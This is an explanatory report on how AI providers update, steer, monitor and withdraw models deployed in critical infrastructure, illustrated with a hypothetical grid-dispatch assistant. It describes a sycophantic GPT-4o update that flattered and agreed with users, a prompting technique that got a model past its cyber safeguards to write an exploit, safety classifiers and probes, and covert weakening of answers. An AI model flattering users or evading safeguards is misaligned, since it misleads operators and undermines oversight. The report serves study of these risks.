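# Provider update and telemetry channels into AI models used in critical infrastructure

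## Models in critical infrastructure and the links their providers keep

The organisations that run electricity grids, waterworks, hospitals, railways and armed forces can buy AI models much as they buy other software. After the sale, the supplier can often replace the model with a newer version, adjust its answers, collect data about its use or switch it off.

The *provider* is the company that develops or serves the model and can change it. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and uses the model in it. A *provider channel* is any path by which a provider can update, steer, monitor or withdraw a model after an operator has deployed it. One installation may have several.

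Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger a population's safety, health, security or economy, such as energy, water, transport, health care and defence. All of them depend on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The US standards agency, NIST, finds OT in every kind of critical infrastructure. Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) covers industrial control systems, transport systems and the automation that runs a building's heating and doors.

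### Why control networks stand apart

A controller that holds the pressure in a gas line cannot restart in the middle of the afternoon the way an office computer can. Stouffer and colleagues explain that the main concern in office systems is keeping data confidential and correct, while in operational technology (OT) human safety comes first and the physical process second. Even a brief stoppage may be unacceptable, so engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines. Many older devices lack encryption, password protection or the spare memory to add them, so the surrounding network has to provide the protection.

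Early control systems had no outside connections. They lost this isolation as cheap standard networking replaced proprietary networking and managers wanted production data on their own screens. Operators now restore some of it by dividing the network into layers. A common scheme, the Purdue model, puts sensors and actuators at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the screens that supervise a process at level 2 and site-wide systems at level 3. Office and business networks occupy levels 4 and 5. Firewalls should let each level communicate only with its neighbours, so an office computer can never address a controller directly. Practice varies more for outgoing traffic. Stouffer and colleagues advise operators to consider rules as strict for outgoing connections as for incoming ones. Some operators install a data diode, which passes data in only one direction.

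These barriers affect updates and telemetry differently. A diode that points outward would let telemetry (data about the model's use or state sent back to the provider) leave a control network, but would block updates from entering by the same link. A model on a provider's servers needs traffic in both directions to receive questions and return answers.

The other safeguard is *change control*, the rule that the operator must test and approve every change before it enters a running system. For OT, Stouffer and colleagues want both the vendor and the operator to test an update thoroughly and then to introduce it in stages. Sometimes the operator must validate the whole system again. This testing delays fixes for known vulnerabilities, and their manual ranks unpatched software among the greatest vulnerabilities a system can have.

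Change control also works only if the operator knows about the change, and operators who use hosted AI models may not. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how providers can alter the instructions, filters and routing around a model while its public name stays the same.

### Where operators use AI models now

Machine learning was at work in infrastructure for many years before chatbots. The fullest official map of its uses comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issued guidance with eight other agencies in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts the uses by Purdue level:

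- At level 1, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state.
- At level 2, models look for early signs of equipment trouble in supervisory data and alert the staff.
- At level 3, they predict maintenance needs from stored operating data and recommend actions.
- At levels 4 and 5, language models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy) help with business processes and the detection of cyberattacks.

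In CISA's account, language models typically stay on the office side and work at most on data that has left the control network. CISA lists established and potential uses together and gives no counts, so the map shows where each kind of model fits but not how common it is.

In September 2026, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, voted to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first filings due within 60 days. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities use AI for inspections, outage management and customer service, and must state whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists much the same uses, including outage modelling. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in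 ‘growing dependency’*, reports that regulators worry that the spread of AI in running public utilities brings new risks to critical infrastructure. The News International lists privacy and fabricated output among the commission's concerns, but does not mention any question about who can change a model once a utility relies on it.

Elsewhere, AI is used mostly for planning and forecasting. Santee Cooper, a utility owned by the state of South Carolina, has partnered with Google to forecast with AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the United States, and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, however, funds tools that help manage grid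 operations and support the staff in real time, according to Larson (2026), *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit have slowed adoption. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. A utility in that position would also struggle to tell whether a model had changed.

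Safety depends most on whether a model advises or acts. In an *advisory* use, such as demand forecasting or maintenance ranking, a person receives the output and decides what to do with it. In an *active* use, the output controls equipment without waiting for a person, as when a level 1 controller shifts load by itself. The same distinction applies in other sectors. A model that summarises a patient's record for a doctor is advisory, while one that sets the rate of an infusion pump is active. A railway model could propose a timetable or throw the points, and a military model could suggest a target to an officer or steer a drone. CISA urges caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before staff notice it.

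A person in the loop protects the equipment only while they keep checking the model's advice. People who rely on a model may miss a warning because the model missed it, and CISA adds that they can lose the skill of running the plant by hand.

### An assistant in the control room

A hypothetical electricity utility serves a mid-sized region. A dispatcher in its control room monitors the network's breakers, transformers and lines. During a storm, a single fault can set off dozens of alarms within a minute, most of them consequences of the first. The utility has bought an assistant built on a language model to help the dispatcher handle these alarms.

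The assistant reads the alarms and proposes an explanation, for instance that a tree has brought down one line and this caused the other alarms. It then drafts a switching order, the written list of steps for disconnecting part of the network so that a crew can work on it. Before anybody touches the line, staff must, in order, open the right breaker, isolate the line on both sides, confirm that it is dead and connect it to earth. A draft that omits the earthing step or names a neighbouring line's breaker could kill a repair worker or black out a hospital.

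The assistant cannot operate anything. A copy of the alarms leaves the control network through a data diode and reaches the assistant on the office side. The draft appears on a separate screen, where the dispatcher compares it with the network diagram, corrects it and approves or rejects it. The dispatcher then issues the order through the ordinary control system. This follows an arrangement that CISA prefers, in which the operator pushes data out of the control network and the AI system has no standing access to that network.

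The use is therefore advisory, and the control network remains isolated. Dispatchers trust the assistant because the utility tested it on several hundred past incidents before putting it into service. If the provider later alters the model, those results no longer describe the version in use. The change can then affect the next switching order through the advice dispatchers receive, even if no data crosses the diode.

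### Six forms of deployment

How much the provider can do depends on how the utility obtains its model. The simplest way is a **provider-hosted service**, where the model runs on the provider's computers and the utility sends each batch of alarms over the internet. The provider controls everything that happens between receiving the alarms and returning the draft.

A **cloud partner's service** places a second company between the model's developer and the utility. A company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs another developer's model in its own data centres and sells access to it. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosting services on four measures of openness, and six services met three of them. The hosts fell short mainly in disclosing the original developer's changes and their own alterations, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. A utility that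 notices a difference in its drafts therefore has two companies to ask about it.

With a **dedicated instance**, the utility rents computing capacity that serves no other customer. The contract may fix the model version and require notice of any replacement. But the machine is in someone else's data centre, and whoever administers it can change what it runs.

An **on-site installation with an online licence** puts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on the utility's own servers. The software contacts the provider periodically to confirm that the licence is valid. That contact may carry little more than a customer number, or it may also carry usage counts, error reports and new software. CISA notes that some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. A utility can therefore acquire such a link without intending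 to buy a model.

An **isolated deployment** has no live connection to the provider. New versions arrive as files, which the utility's staff inspect and carry in. Some classified military systems work this way.

Finally, a developer may publish **open weights** for anyone to download. Abraham and Bucknall left out open-weight releases without a hosted service, because they define silent updates as a feature of hosting. A downloaded copy on the utility's own machines stays the same until the utility changes it. If the utility pays a hosting company to run the same weights, that company becomes its provider and gains the powers that come with hosting the model.

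Most of the table below depends on who administers the computer that runs the model and whether it has a live connection to the provider. To *update* is to replace or alter the model or the software around it. To *steer* is to change the model's answers while it serves requests, for instance with added instructions or filters. To *monitor* is to receive data about the model's use or state. To *withdraw* is to end the operator's access. The entries describe usual arrangements. A contract can forbid a provider from using one of these powers, but the provider still has the technical ability to use it.

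| Form of deployment | Update | Steer | Monitor | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud partner's service | Yes, with or through the partner | Yes, with or through the partner | The partner can; the provider's view depends on their agreement | Yes, and so can the partner |
| Dedicated instance | Yes, often with notice | Yes | Yes, within contract limits | Yes |
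| On-site installation with online licence | Only if the operator installs the update or allows automatic ones | Only if the software accepts remote settings | Licence checks, and whatever else the software sends | Yes, if the software stops without a valid licence |
| Isolated deployment | No live power; the operator decides which files enter | No, apart from filters already in the software | No, unless the operator hands over records | No live power; the provider can stop supplying new versions |
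| Open weights on the operator's machines | No | No | No | No; the developer can only stop publishing new versions |

When the utility moves the assistant onto its own servers, the provider loses only some of its powers. The utility gains a say over updates and most steering, but an expired licence could still shut down the assistant in the middle of a storm. Cutting the last connection removes that danger, but the utility must then find faults by itself and fetch every correction.

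Some people see a provider's update and telemetry channel as a means of oversight. A provider that can observe its model at work may notice a dangerous fault or misuse that no single customer would recognise, and can then correct the model everywhere at once or stop it. Others see the channel as a way in for attackers. Anyone who breaks into the provider, bribes one of its employees or compels the company by law could use it to reach every operator that depends on that provider. CISA warns in particular of AI systems that open new routes of attack from the internet.

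## How providers update deployed models

The utility's assistant sends a batch of alarms to a model by name and gets a draft back. The quality of that draft depends on the model, the instructions and documents that accompany the alarms, and the software that runs the model. The provider can change all of these remotely while the utility keeps sending the same requests to the same model name.

### What an update changes

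Further training changes a model most deeply because it alters the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, a model in the chatbot ChatGPT. Engineers train a base model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one candidate update. It released five major updates this way in about a year.

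A provider can also store the weights less precisely (*quantization*) just to save money. Most answers stay about as good. But a model generates text by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, and a small numerical change can reverse a close choice, such as one between two breaker numbers in a switching order.

Much of what shapes an answer lies outside the weights:

- The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that goes to the model with every request. One new sentence about brevity could shorten the drafts.
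- *Retrieval* software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the request. After a change to the search, the model might receive an outdated switching procedure.
- *Tools* are programs that the model can call, for instance to look up whether a breaker is open.
- The *serving software* distributes requests among computers and turns the model's calculations into text.
- The *client program* runs on the operator's own machines, assembles each request and displays the reply.

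Providers can also adjust the filters on requests and replies, the rules that route requests between models, and the amount of computation a model may use for a reply. Abraham and Bucknall place most of these changes in a system layer, separate from the model layer that holds the weights. They add a surface layer for differences between a provider's chatbot and its application programming interface (API), the connection through which an operator's software sends requests. They argue that current governance rules focus mainly on the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

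### How an update reaches an operator who changed nothing

Before release, OpenAI runs a candidate model through fixed sets of test questions and safety evaluations. Experienced staff also talk to it, looking for faults the automatic tests miss. OpenAI then gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage habits with everyone else's. If the results look good, the rollout to all users can take as little as two days.

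For a hosted model, the provider carries out that rollout entirely on its own servers, directing a growing share of requests to the new version. Eventually, these requests include the utility's alarms. The utility doesn't install or restart anything, so its change control procedure never begins. The provider's tests are unlikely to include the utility's switching orders. An update can raise the average score on coding and conversation but make drafts of these orders worse for one kind of substation.

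### Snapshots and aliases

Providers offer some protection against this through how they name their models. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, with its own identifier. An *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. If the utility's software requests an alias, the provider can replace the whole model behind it. If the software requests a snapshot, a practice developers call *pinning*, the utility keeps that version until it chooses another or the provider retires it.

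A provider can change the model behind an alias many times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall traced it through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Google's auto-updated aliases point to the latest stable model, according to its documentation. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

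A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or refers to a fixed snapshot. The dated name gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5, but Anthropic has given fixed snapshots of its Claude models names without dates since the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists that model as claude-sonnet-5-5, which looks like an alias. Even Abraham and Bucknall cite claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage and describe that generation's names as fixed in another. An engineer at the utility would have to check the documentation for every name in use.

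Pinning a model to a dated snapshot at best keeps the weights the same. The provider can still change the filters, the instructions it adds and the serving software. Developers can make a snapshot's answers to repeated questions more consistent by setting its *temperature*, the amount of randomness in its choice of words, to zero, but they cannot use this setting to confirm that the same snapshot is still running.

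The same model can also behave differently from one host to another. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact four-bit number format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published its precision. A utility that tested the model with one host and bought it from another would therefore be running something slightly different from what it tested.

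### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to measure how far customers can track such changes. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models, as well as the seven hosts. Its 29 questions deal with versioning, change logs, retirement, safety evaluations and related matters. The researchers used only public evidence, such as documentation, contract terms and the API responses an ordinary account receives. When a page had changed, they checked archived copies from up to a year earlier.

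All nine providers expose identifiers with a version or a date. Only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to. None lets an outsider match an API response to the version that the provider evaluated for safety.

This last result arises because the published tests are not linked to the service. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main without saying which dated snapshot produced them. Some of Anthropic's figures for dangerous capabilities, however, are the highest from several internal versions. Its customers also have to trust the model name in the API's reply, because no public method confirms that the weights, instructions and filters match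 those in the report. Linking a report to a deployed version is technically possible, as the host Replicate already labels each version with a fingerprint calculated from its contents.

None of the seven providers that offer both a chatbot and an API disclose which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. So a dispatcher at the utility who tries out a question in the public chatbot learns little about how the control-room assistant will answer it.

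A single rater scored the whole Scorecard. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the providers, so the level of agreement between raters is unknown. The researchers searched for counterexamples on every question where all providers scored zero, which makes those results more reliable. The Scorecard measures only what companies disclose. A provider with a low score may keep meticulous internal records, but a utility cannot use them without access.

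### Three updates that went wrong

Companies' post-mortems show that a change can pass the provider's tests and still cause problems. In April 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4o new training that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to flatter and agree with the user. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company did not announce it in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

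OpenAI recognised the problem over the following weekend from users' feedback and its own monitoring. A similar fault in the control-room assistant would be hard to spot. If a dispatcher guessed wrongly which line was down, the assistant might agree and draft an order for that line, and the dispatcher would take its agreement as a second opinion.

Anthropic's trouble in August and September 2025 involved no new training at all. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults in the serving software:

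- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted the output. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, disturbed the step that selects the next word from the likeliest candidates.

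Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. According to The Decoder, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Anthropic thanked users in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) notes that an earlier serving fault had affected two larger Claude models for 56.5 hours. Pinning a model version would not have protected users from these faults, because they were in the systems serving the model rather than in its weights.

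Some users suspected that Anthropic had degraded the models to save money. The company denied this and said that it never lowers quality because of demand. Customers see only worse answers, so they cannot tell whether the cause is a bug or a cost-saving measure.

In the spring of 2026, the fault was in a product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about Claude Code, a program in which Claude writes and edits software, to three changes. The company first lowered the default *reasoning effort*, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Anthropic explained this change in a message inside the program, but most users kept the new default even after further notices.

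The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later step, so the model lost the record of why it had chosen its actions. A control room could easily meet these conditions, since its assistant may sit idle through a calm night and then have to work through a long fault when a storm arrives.

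The third change added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing revealed no harm. Anthropic found a 3% drop in quality on one test only after it removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

Users again noticed the faults first. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the model had become more likely to change code without studying it first. A utility that kept its assistant's past drafts could make a similar comparison.

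| Change | Took effect | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophantic training update | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Corrupted Claude output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Compiler bug in Claude's serving software | Late August 2025 | Early September 2025 | Almost two weeks |
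| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code's repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

Both companies promised to change their methods. OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and treat behavioural faults as grounds for stopping a release. Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce quality, it promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. A gradual rollout limits the damage from a bad update, but it means that two utilities, or two dispatchers in the same room, can use different versions on the same day.

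The companies also announce changes to some products more fully than others. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists updates to the core instructions in the company's website and phone apps. One commenter quoted by InfoQ complained that Anthropic had changed Claude Code's prompt without telling users, even though it had published test results obtained with the old prompt.

### Client programs and remote settings

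Anthropic said the three faults in the spring of 2026 did not affect the API. A utility whose own software called the model directly would therefore have avoided them, while one that had bought an assistant built on Claude Code could have been affected. A client program determines much of what the model receives, including the system prompt, the effort setting and the record of earlier steps.

Client programs can also change quickly. Version 2.1.116 ended the trouble on 20 April. By 18 September, Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* had reached version 2.1.277, an average of about one version number a day. A utility that normally spends weeks testing a software update would have to skip most versions.

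A utility that refuses new versions of a program may still receive changes, because many programs fetch settings from their maker's server. When such a program starts, it reports its version and the customer's account to the server, then downloads settings that switch features on or off. Depending on the program, these settings may select the default model, the wording of the instructions or the available tools. The program file and its version number stay the same, so an engineer who compared the file with the copy the utility had tested would find no difference.

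Server-side settings also let a company give different features to different groups, so its staff may not see the same behavior as its customers. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the deletion bug partly because its staff were in a server-side experiment that excluded outside customers.

This matters most when the utility runs the model on its own servers under a licence that is checked online. The weights on disk may be exactly those the utility tested, while the program that runs them receives new settings over the connection used to check the licence. If the utility blocks that connection, the program may continue with its built-in settings or fail to start.

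### Retirement of old versions

A utility that pins a snapshot and accepts no new settings still cannot keep a hosted model indefinitely. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four stages of a model's life. An active model is fully supported, while a legacy model no longer receives updates. A deprecated model still works, but it has a retirement date and a recommended replacement, and Anthropic warns that it is likely to be less reliable. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation.

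Providers can remove a feature before they retire the model that offers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company deprecated the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 October 2026 and set its removal for 30 November, when requests for it would start returning an error. A utility that relied on fast mode for quick answers during storms would have had one month to choose a substitute, test it and train its dispatchers.

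Retirement dates also depend on who runs the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, whereas Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, as Abraham and Bucknall found. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, but Bedrock kept it until August 2026. A utility that buys through a cloud partner can therefore keep a model several months longer, but it would still have to replace its model repeatedly over the long life of its control equipment.

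A successor also does not always work with existing software. Anthropic lists five changes in Claude Sonnet 5.5 that affect software written for Sonnet 5. One is that the new model returns an error if the software forces it to use a tool. If the utility's software forces the model to look up each breaker's position before drafting an order, its engineers would have to rewrite that safeguard before they could compare the two models' drafts.

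### The case for fast updates

Despite these problems, central updates also let a provider repair a model for many customers at once. If one utility found that the assistant omitted the earthing step whenever a line had two sources of supply, the provider could confirm the fault, add a corrective instruction the same day and retrain the model later. Every utility on the hosted service would receive the correction, including those that had never encountered the fault. Operators with isolated copies would get it later, and some might never install it.

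OpenAI's rollback of GPT‑4o in April 2025 shows how quickly a provider can change a deployed model. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and individual installations could not have reached them all in a day.

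However, the same route had delivered the flawed model to them in two days. In the other episodes, diagnosis took far longer than repair. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug. A fast channel helps to repair a fault only after someone has noticed and understood it, and in these cases customers did much of the noticing. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests will not catch everything and that real use helps to reveal subtler problems. Relying on real use in this way may be reasonable for a chatbot, but in a control room the provider would be testing its model on live switching orders.

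An urgent repair can also introduce a new fault. If the provider adds an instruction about earthing, the utility still needs to know whether its other drafts are as good as before. Anthropic's length limit was also a single short instruction, and its harm became apparent only after customers had begun using it.

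## How providers steer a model's answers at run time

A provider can also change individual answers without releasing a new model or client program. This *run-time steering* uses added instructions, classifiers, routing or changes to the model's internal activity, and it can depend on a request's content or sender. The utility's assistant might draft a hundred switching orders as usual, then draft the next one differently because of a phrase in an alarm.

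### Before the model answers

When a batch of alarms arrives, the provider's software can add instructions to it. Some, like the system prompt, accompany every request. Others may depend on the content. For example, if a dispatcher asks about disabling equipment, the software may add an instruction to the question telling the model to keep its answer general. The utility gets back a normal-looking draft, perhaps a vaguer one, with no sign that the provider added anything.

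The request may then pass through a *safety classifier*, a smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Developers train it on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and it typically scores each new request for likely harm. The provider chooses the score at which the classifier intervenes. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also more innocent requests.

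Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a two-stage screen against cyberattacks. A *probe* checks all traffic by reading the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Suspicious conversations go to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block them. By default, Anthropic's Messages API responds to a blocked request with a refusal, including a reason and a category, instead of an answer.

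The provider can instead *route* the request to another model. Anthropic's apps automatically send requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and show a notice naming the model that answered. API customers can opt in to the same fallback, and the response then records the switch. A provider could technically switch models without giving notice. Even if it gives notice, the dispatcher won't see that another model wrote the draft if the utility's software ignores that notice.

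### Inside the model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents a token as a long list of activations. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to traits of the output, such as caution or flattery. To find one, engineers can record the activations for cautious and careless answers and subtract one average from the other. They can then add the result to the activations while the model is working:

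h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token at a chosen layer. The *steering vector* v is a list of the same length that points in the direction of the trait. The number α (alpha) sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. The new list h′ replaces h and goes on to the next layer.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, h = (2, 1), and the second tracked caution, so that v = (0, 1). Adding αv with α = 3 gives (2, 4), which raises caution without changing the other activation. Real models have thousands of activations per token, and later layers mix them, so steering towards caution can alter other traits too. Anthropic also steers models in its safety tests. When it steered Mythos 5 to be less aware of being graded, the model communicated differently in coding tasks.

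A provider can also swap in a small change to the weights. In *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, engineers usually freeze the original model and train a small add-on. A common kind of add-on changes a table of weights W by adding the product of two much smaller tables, W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The provider can keep this add-on in memory and apply it only to chosen requests.

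With either method, the reply can arrive in the usual format and under the usual model name. The utility cannot inspect a hosted model's activations or weights, so it could look for signs of steering only in the draft itself.

Finally, an output classifier can read the answer as the model writes it or once it is complete. If the classifier flags the answer, the utility may see a draft that breaks off, a refusal or another model's answer. Safeguards can also intervene late in a long task. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can attack the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns.

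### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but has additional safeguards. The launch announcement described classifiers that detect risky requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a rival). It said that when a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would be told.

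In the 319-page system card, Anthropic also wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken its answers through methods such as modified prompts, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original passage, which includes the words "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

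*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected within those organisations could be much larger. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would be weakening about 30% of their answers. The share would be lower if they were heavy users, as AI developers probably are.

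Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. The company admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the ban.

Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected their responses:

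- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, noted that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, and so would widen its lead.
- Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, warned that the limits could weaken the AI part of research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

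Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones. On Interconnects, he objected to making a model less capable without telling the user, and asked why Anthropic had not also used a visible classifier for AI research. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also defends Anthropic's right to stop others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, but calls the original method a serious mistake.

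Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

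Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to describe the first version as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and to disclose that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. The company launched a later version, but the prototypes show that trying to limit one ability can disrupt a model's reasoning more broadly.

In November 2026, after the reversal, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, including AI research. Anthropic replied that it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June and attributed some of the recent reports to overcaution (Levytam, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026). The company had limited some AI research abilities in a later model, Fable 5.2, by changing its training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team as saying that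 these limits affect capability but do not covertly sabotage work.

Some users offered Claude's admissions as proof of sabotage. The entrepreneur Drew Breunig replied that questioning a model proves nothing, because models almost always apologise, even when they made the right choice. Similarly, a dispatcher could not determine whether sabotage caused a poor draft by asking the assistant.

### Visible filters and false alarms

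Anthropic soon had to strengthen Fable 5's visible filters too. Amazon researchers had found a prompting technique that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) announced a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

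The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no rate for these false alarms. Some are deliberate, since Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It calls this range of requests a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who finds a minor way around the classifier may then only get an answer to a harmless request inside the margin.

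In this case, though, customers were left worse off for a modest gain in security. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic said the Amazon technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

How often a customer triggers such a filter depends heavily on the work, so a specialised operator can learn little about its own requests from an average across all customers. At launch, Anthropic reported that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests practical command-line tasks, it recorded a fallback in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that benchmark, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

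The provider can also move the boundary without releasing a new model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic retuned the biology classifier in August and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A hospital using Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results might then have received many more answers from Fable 5 and fewer from Opus 4.8, even though its own software and the model name had not changed.

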